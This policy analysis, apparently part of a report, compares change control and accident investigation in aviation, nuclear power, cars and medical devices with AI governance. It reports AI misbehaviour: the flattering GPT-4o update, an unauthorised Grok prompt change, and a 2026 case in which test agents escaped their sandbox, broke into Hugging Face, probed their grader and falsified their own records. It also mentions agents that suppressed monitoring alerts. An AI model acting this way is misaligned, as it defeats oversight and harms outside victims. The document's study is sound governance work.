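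A changed aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, but *Designation of applicable regulations* in the US Code of Federal Regulations allows exceptions. Boeing relied on these exceptions for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

The test for American reactors, 10 CFR 50.59, is more exact. An operator needs the NRC's approval to change its plant or procedures if the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, or meets any of eight criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. Four criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction already in the safety analysis. Two cover changes that could cause a different type of accident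 or a malfunction with a different result. The other two cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material and changes to the method of calculation, so an operator cannot make a modification look harmless by switching to a more favourable method.

An operator can probably replace an emergency pump with an equivalent one from another maker without asking the regulator. But if it gives the main and backup pumps the same new software controller, one bug could stop both. If the safety analysis doesn't cover that failure, the operator has to ask the regulator before making the change.

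When a change doesn't need approval, the operator must still record why. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can therefore check decisions not to seek approval, which are the decisions a company is most tempted to get wrong.

The word "minimal" is harder to define. The NRC (1999) introduced the term when it revised the rule. For radiation doses, its staff proposed a limit of 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline, with a lower ceiling for some accidents. An NRC advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%.

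The committee also wanted to know how the NRC would manage a series of small changes. If the calculated dose is 5 units and the limit is 25, the first change may add 2 units, which is 10% of the gap. The second may add 1.8, which is 10% of the remaining gap. After ten such changes the dose is about 18, although each increase was minimal by itself. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC accepted an alternative to the eight criteria, based on an analysis of the plant's risk.

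Carmakers are closer to AI providers because they change products that customers already own, often wirelessly. Under the UN's Regulation 156 (2021), which the EU and Japan apply and the United States does not, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must then keep an auditable register of the software in every approved system before and after each update. The register includes data such as hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file.

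The manufacturer must record whether each update adds or enables a function that the car lacked at approval, and whether the old test results still cover the modified car. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or put itself into a safe state. Under India's parallel standard, the test agency periodically audits whether the manufacturer's own decisions about updates were appropriate, according to ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024).

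The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in allowing for frequent change. Its guidance on AI medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer get approval for a range of future changes along with the device. In a change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

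For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it as more hospitals supply scans, and commit in advance to a test and a pass mark. The manufacturer could then release every retrained version that passes. Extending the program to find tumours as well would fall outside the plan and, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, would need a new submission.

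The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance defined the pass mark as part of the plan and recommended test data independent of the training data, generally from different sites. It also covered devices that retrain themselves automatically. A competitor seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. This keeps the standard for the next company from shifting with each update.

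### How MCAS outgrew its safety analysis

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

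In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a range of nearly 5. Test flights in early 2016 showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to those conditions. They removed the g-force requirement, because a slow aircraft near a stall may not produce a high g-force, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it, so repeated activations could push the stabiliser much further than 2.5 degrees.

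The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This broke long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). In the original design, a faulty sensor alone could not have triggered MCAS in ordinary flight because the g-force would have been too low, but after the redesign it could. Under the nuclear rule, this change would have required prior approval because it made a malfunction with a new result possible.

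Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would react within a few seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing reassessed MCAS after the redesign but did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not.

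The training decision went wrong in the same way. In March 2016, the month of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA approved the request, but that description was true only of the old version. In November he found out in a simulator that MCAS now ran at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, but Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots misled the FAA about MCAS.

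Delegation made all this easier. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and it eventually let those at Boeing approve the safety assessment covering MCAS. The people best placed to warn the FAA therefore worked for a company in a hurry to sell the aircraft. In 2013, Boeing staff had discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and training. One of the authorised employees agreed. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

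Faulty angle-of-attack readings set off MCAS soon after take-off in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and it repeatedly forced the planes' noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five causes that the committee's Democratic staff later named: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the authorised employees, and Boeing's influence over its regulator.

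Boeing keeps records of every part in every airliner, and its engineers documented the new version of MCAS. But the change did not force anyone to reopen the FAA's copy of the safety assessment or the decisions on manuals and training, all of which depended on the old version. Links from each version to the documents and decisions that depend on it are as important in a configuration record as version numbers.

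### What an AI provider would have to version

The behaviour of an AI service depends on much more than the model. The table lists what a provider would have to record, with an example of a change that should need approval beforehand.

| Item | What it is | Change that should need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Any further training before release |
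| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions to the model, which it reads before each conversation | A new instruction on a sensitive subject |
| Filters | Programs that block requests or answers, with the scores at which they do so | A higher score before blocking |
| Monitors | Programs that watch for misuse or misbehaviour, and the rules for who responds to an alert | A longer time allowed for a response |
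| Tool permissions | What an agent may read, run, send or connect to | Access to the internet or to payments |
| Test sets | The questions and tasks behind each safety result | Removal of a group of hard cases |
| Thresholds | The levels at which a stated action becomes due | A more lenient level |
| Safety framework | The provider's published promises | A weaker promise |

Test sets belong on the list because a score can improve simply because the test got easier. If a provider drops the 500 requests its filter handles worst from the test set, the miss rate falls without making anyone safer.

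The provider also has to record which versions ran together, because a filter that works well with one version of a model may work badly with the next. A single number can identify the whole combination, as the UN's identification numbers do for car software. Providers often run several versions at once to compare them, so they would need to tag each answer with the number of the combination that produced it. Otherwise an investigator would know which combinations were in use on a given day but not which one produced a particular user's answer.

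### The GPT-4o and Grok cases

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

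OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it had versioned the weights. Its published rules for its models already included one against flattering users, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Linking each known hazard to a test would have shown that flattery had none. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and to approve each model's behaviour explicitly.

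Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. The change involved no new model, but Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

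A version record would have quickly shown what changed and when, but would not have stopped the change. To prevent such changes, the software that serves the model has to reject any prompt without a recorded approval from a second person. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a change, as long as the published text is everything the model receives. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a change to code "upstream" of the account that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Code that assembles the prompt therefore needs the same controls as the prompt itself.

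### Changes to the promises

A provider can also change the rules by which it judges its models. In April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It wrote that document partly to meet the EU Code.

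Anthropic withdrew a larger promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. There is a serious argument for this change, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a threshold loses much of its force if the action it triggers depends on what competitors are doing.

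Providers need to revise their frameworks because a fixed one would leave out the newest risks. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework in December 2023 and considers it obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large providers to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code must keep a changelog with version numbers, dates and reasons, and give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days. OpenAI says it will publish a changelog and reasons within 30 days of a material update, after presenting the update to two boards or board committees for oversight.

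These duties require a provider to explain a change, but neither the state nor the AI Office has to approve it first. A reactor operator needs the NRC's permission to change the technical specifications in its licence. The duties may also not cover the most important promises. OpenAI names the Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law, and says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for California. A company could therefore weaken a voluntary promise that goes beyond the law without changing the document the law covers. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring companies to give notice 30 days *before* weakening any safety promise, whichever document it appears in.

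The EU Code also covers reports on individual models. OpenAI undertakes to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a new way of using the model, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether an update is due, but it can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This resembles the aviation system, in which the company classifies its own changes. It would be stronger if OpenAI also had to record for inspectors why a change did not need a new assessment, as nuclear rules require.

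### Approval when the system changes every day

Putting every change through the approval process for a new aircraft engine would make an AI service less safe, because the process is too slow for urgent fixes. A provider may adjust its filters several times a day, and if a new attack is spreading on social media, waiting a month for approval would do more harm than a hasty fix.

None of the four industries works that way, and their rules can be combined. For the photo service, staff could block a new phrase immediately, as long as the software recorded the change and ran the standard tests. They could retrain the filter every week under a plan approved in advance, modelled on the FDA's. Each new version would have to miss no more than one of 60,000 fresh test requests and refuse no more than, say, 0.5% of harmless ones. It would go to a small share of users first, and the software would restore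 the previous version if complaints rose sharply. The pass mark would stay fixed, so that 50 small declines could not add up to a large one.

An AI provider would need approval before introducing a new image model, publishing pictures in a new place or loosening a threshold. Under this rule, xAI would have had to stop and reassess before letting @Grok edit pictures in public threads. Emergencies need a separate procedure. American reactor operators may depart from their licence conditions when public safety requires immediate action, provided a senior licensed operator approves. An AI provider could similarly switch off a feature first and complete the record afterwards.

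Sorting changes to the weights is harder than sorting changes to the software around them. An aircraft engineer can usually see that a new cabin light has no effect on the wing, but nobody can tell by looking at a small change in a model's training which behaviors it will leave unchanged. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code. A provider should therefore treat further training as a major change unless an approved plan covers it, and rerun all its safety tests each time, which is expensive but mostly automatic.

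An approved plan can also miss problems that its tests don't detect. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed a plan based on the tests OpenAI was using in April 2025, but expert testers noticed something wrong. A plan for retraining a model should therefore include people who try it without a script and can hold back a version that has passed everything else.

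## What should happen after an AI safety incident?

Testing misses some dangerous behaviour, such as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o. The five demands on AI providers therefore include an independent review after an incident. Aviation has the most developed system for such reviews, and it separates finding out what happened from punishing anyone.

### How aviation investigates accidents

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization. The country where an airliner crashes must open an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent more accidents. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unrestricted access to the wreckage and the recordings. Police and courts can inquire into blame, but must do so separately.

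In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft best, but they work under the NTSB's direction, and the NTSB alone writes the conclusions. By law, nobody can use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although claimants can use the underlying facts.

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, and the airline must preserve the recordings after an accident. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, because people who fear prosecution say less. Investigators must issue a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if they can. Authorities that receive a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days with the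 action they plan to take or their reasons for taking none.

The investigation of a collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows the value of the Board's independence. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguard to separate them from airliners and had failed to act on recommendations to move them. An investigator employed by the FAA would have found it harder to blame the agency.

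The same case shows that a recommendation can achieve little by itself. Tracking recommendations reveals which ones have been neglected, but somebody else has to act on them. The Board has urged since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported that congressional negotiators agreed to require it for civilian aircraft only in November 2026 and had still not settled the rules for the military.

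### Reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what it meant to be cleared for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

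The FAA responded with a confidential reporting scheme, which pilots distrusted because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took it over in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, and then they remove the names and share the lessons.

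The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine industries and rates NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a non-regulator. It finds that few systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports needed for learning. A government that wants both may have to build two systems.

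Nuclear operators have less choice about what to report. They must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and usually follow up within 60 days with a written report on the cause, the repairs and any similar past events. The NRC publishes most of these reports.

Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7, and Three Mile Island is at level 5. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if enough layers of protection fail. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. Nothing had leaked from the hole, but the event was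 rated level 3.

### What AI providers have to report

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York has since completed its RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. The table compares the three sets of rules that matter most to American and European providers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
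|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's | A serious incident involving the model: disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
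| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the provider determines that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
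| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No, but one can oblige the provider to update its risk report |
| Internal use | Yes, if a trigger applies | Yes, if a trigger applies | Unclear for a model that nobody outside the company can use |
| Training | Not addressed separately | Not addressed separately | The Code covers development, but the same doubt applies |

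California's deception trigger sensibly excludes tests designed to provoke deception, since otherwise every successful test would count as an incident. But a model could escape from a laboratory, break into another company and copy its files without meeting any of the American triggers, as long as nobody was hurt or deceived and the damage stayed below the catastrophic level. The EU's trigger for cybersecurity breaches fits such a case much better.

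All three reporting deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may have nothing to report. None of the rules requires the provider to tell the victim.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. The main source for what happened inside OpenAI is the company's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

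| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
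| 5 July | After the service fails, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repair it, and testing resumes two days later |
| 8 July | Agents get online again by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
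| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it announced the breach, but it did not know who had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI told the victim the same day it connected the two events, and told the public a day later. A disclosure to regulators on that schedule would have met every deadline in the table. But about six weeks before the break-in, some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, and OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The people who handled the July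 outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another and, like TWA's pilots in 1974, needed a warning that other people already had.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. When agents could not succeed honestly, they kept going and tried riskier things. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on this test.

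### What the outsiders saw

OpenAI invited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR staff members to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they found gaps in the data, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of the actions and reasoning of individual agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

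METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers online as a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated marker would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked. OpenAI's account includes this belief too, but gives it a different emphasis, which affects the remedy. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible would do more than better protection for the answers, which would do little about agents that already have them. OpenAI now says it is training its models this way.

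The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, but those METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

METR's investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their work. Most of the records were far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose, though it saw no sign of this.

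### What an aviation inquiry would have added

An investigation under Annex 13 would probably have been slower. OpenAI and METR published within about five weeks of the discovery, whereas aviation allows a year for a final report. The larger differences are in control over the investigation.

OpenAI decided whether to invite anyone, and it agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first use of the internet in May and the week after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. An accident investigator would have treated these questions as central. In the Washington collision, the most important finding concerned decisions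 the FAA had made long before the flight.

OpenAI also controlled the evidence. METR could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems, and it could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. Restricting a dangerous model is reasonable, but an investigator would want supervised access to it, just as a crash investigator would want access to the wreckage of an aircraft. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the system hosting it to alter messages. METR thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. AI providers need to keep logs where the agents being recorded cannot reach them, just as aircraft carry flight recorders built to survive a crash.

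The publication terms differed too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. Under Annex 13, participating countries can comment on a draft, and investigators must append any comment they reject, if asked, but nobody outside the investigating authority can delete a finding. METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. It also says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have that worry.

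Nobody outside OpenAI is formally tracking its safety fixes. In August, the company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. It also required monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than a month later, staff were slow to stop the training run of 20 September. An outside body tracking the promises might have asked OpenAI to rehearse stopping a run before then.

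### The cost of late notice

Hugging Face discovered its intruder within days, but other victims may depend on the provider to tell them. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

Until a government knows about an intrusion, it cannot close the security gap, check whether anyone else has used it, or warn patients if the intruder saw their records. Evidence can disappear in the meantime, since many organisations keep detailed server logs for only a few months. Some of the delay may not be the provider's fault, because it may take weeks to notice what its agent did. This is a reason for better monitoring as well as shorter deadlines.

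A stricter deadline in California would not help Australia unless the state agency passed the report on. Annex 13 addresses this problem in aviation by requiring the country where an accident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. An AI rule could similarly require a provider to inform the owner of any system its model enters without permission, perhaps within 24 hours of discovery, and to send a fuller account later.

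### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

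The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. It says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

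OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published its own detailed report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Lawsuits like this could make companies less open. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one from October about internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Legal risk was already a factor in OpenAI's response in July, when the security firm CrowdStrike assisted the company's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way so they can keep the findings confidential.

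On the other hand, the figure of 80 incidents did not come from voluntary disclosure. If the state's account is right, the public learned of it only because an official with legal powers had asked. It is too early to tell whether the suit has changed what companies publish. Airlines face lawsuits after almost every fatal crash and still cooperate with investigators, largely because the law keeps the Board's conclusions separate from claims for damages. AI companies have no such protected channel, so a document that shares a safety lesson could also become evidence against the company that wrote it.

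### Proposals for an AI incident regime

METR proposed outside investigations of AI safety incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. In its August investigation, METR had much less access than it had asked for.

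Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more complete scheme, modelled on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then investigate the cause and order every relevant provider to make improvements.

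This definition includes near misses without anyone having to list them in advance. Suppose OpenAI's case had claimed that agents in its tests could not reach the internet. The events of 26 May would have disproved the claim, and a report the next day would have reached the government more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. As written, though, Ortega's scheme covers only publicly available models, and an internal research model drove the July attack. Ortega notes that the same kind of case could be written for internal use, and the events of summer 2026 are a strong reason to do so.

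The definition also gives providers a reason to claim as little as possible. A company that writes "we have reasonable safeguards" will rarely see an event that contradicts it, while one that promises a specific response time must report every failure to meet it. The agency would therefore have to reject vague safety cases. It would also need a way to sort a few alarming reports from thousands of minor ones. The nuclear scale is a good model for this. An incident in which agents got through several layers of protection could rank high even if they did no harm.

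Another weakness is that Ortega gives one agency the power both to investigate incidents and to order changes. If its earlier orders had contributed to an incident, it would have to investigate itself. American aviation avoids this by leaving rule-making to a separate agency, the FAA, but as a result investigators' recommendations can wait 18 years for action.

Congress is considering narrower proposals. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown even if nobody was hurt, and Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most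 serious cases within 48 hours. The bill would not create a body to investigate incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, that a separate bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, so a new board would need legal powers and some protection from dismissal.

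### Should people who report get immunity?

The case for immunity is that insiders usually learn of near misses first and have the most to lose by reporting them. At OpenAI, the team that noticed agents online in late May had information that the July responders needed. A confidential channel to a body like NASA might have carried the warning to other companies as well. Whistleblower laws only partly help, because they protect employees who report someone else's wrongdoing better than those who report their own mistakes.

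Opponents reasonably object that immunity for companies could let them escape the consequences of a reckless decision by reporting it, leaving victims with nothing. The objection is much weaker against NASA's scheme, which protects individuals, excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and leaves victims free to sue. An AI version could give employees the same protection, while the law required companies to report serious incidents. A company that reported on time might get a smaller fine, but courts would still have access to the facts in its report.

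The aviation scheme may work less well at an AI company. A pilot who reports a confusing runway approach will probably have to fly it again, so the report protects the pilot as well as the passengers. An AI engineer who reports an escaped agent may mainly delay the next release, which could cost colleagues money, while the danger from the agent may fall on strangers. Immunity removes the fear of government punishment but not the pressure from an employer.

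## What evidence can regulators demand from AI providers today?

METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI controlled what METR saw. A regulator with legal powers does not need an invitation, but what it can learn depends on what evidence it is allowed to demand.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose the photo-editing service reports that its filters missed one of 60,000 test requests, which meets its threshold. An official wants to know whether to believe the report.

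The service's published safety framework establishes what the company promised, including the threshold and the action that follows a failed test. Signatories of the EU Code must also show in their frameworks who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A regulator can therefore learn from the framework whom to question, but not whether anyone follows it.

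An internal risk assessment records what the company believed at a given time. Because xAI had put its reasoning about sexual deepfakes in writing, the Canadian privacy commissioner could find the faulty assumption.

Test logs contain each request, the model's answer and the mark it received, but only for tests that were run. The official might find in the logs that testers originally counted three misses and that a manager reclassified two of them as harmless, which the one-line summary would not have shown. With three misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.3 in 10,000, and the service fails its own test.

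Incident records show how safeguards fail in real use, but only where the company noticed.

Officials who can access the model through its interface can send their own requests and may find gaps that the provider missed. But if a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore need a version with reduced safeguards.

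With access to a model's internals, specialists can run deeper tests. They can train a copy a little further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. These methods are still immature, and specialists may have to work on the provider's own computers to reduce the risk of the model being stolen.

Interviews are the best way to learn why people made a decision. The manager who reclassified the two pictures may have had a good reason, or may have been trying to meet a launch date. Staff can also describe tests that one person proposed and another cancelled, which may not appear in any log. Witnesses forget things and have their own interests, so their accounts need checking. British MPs did some of this checking in October 2026, when they heard evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and immediately put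 it to current representatives of the companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

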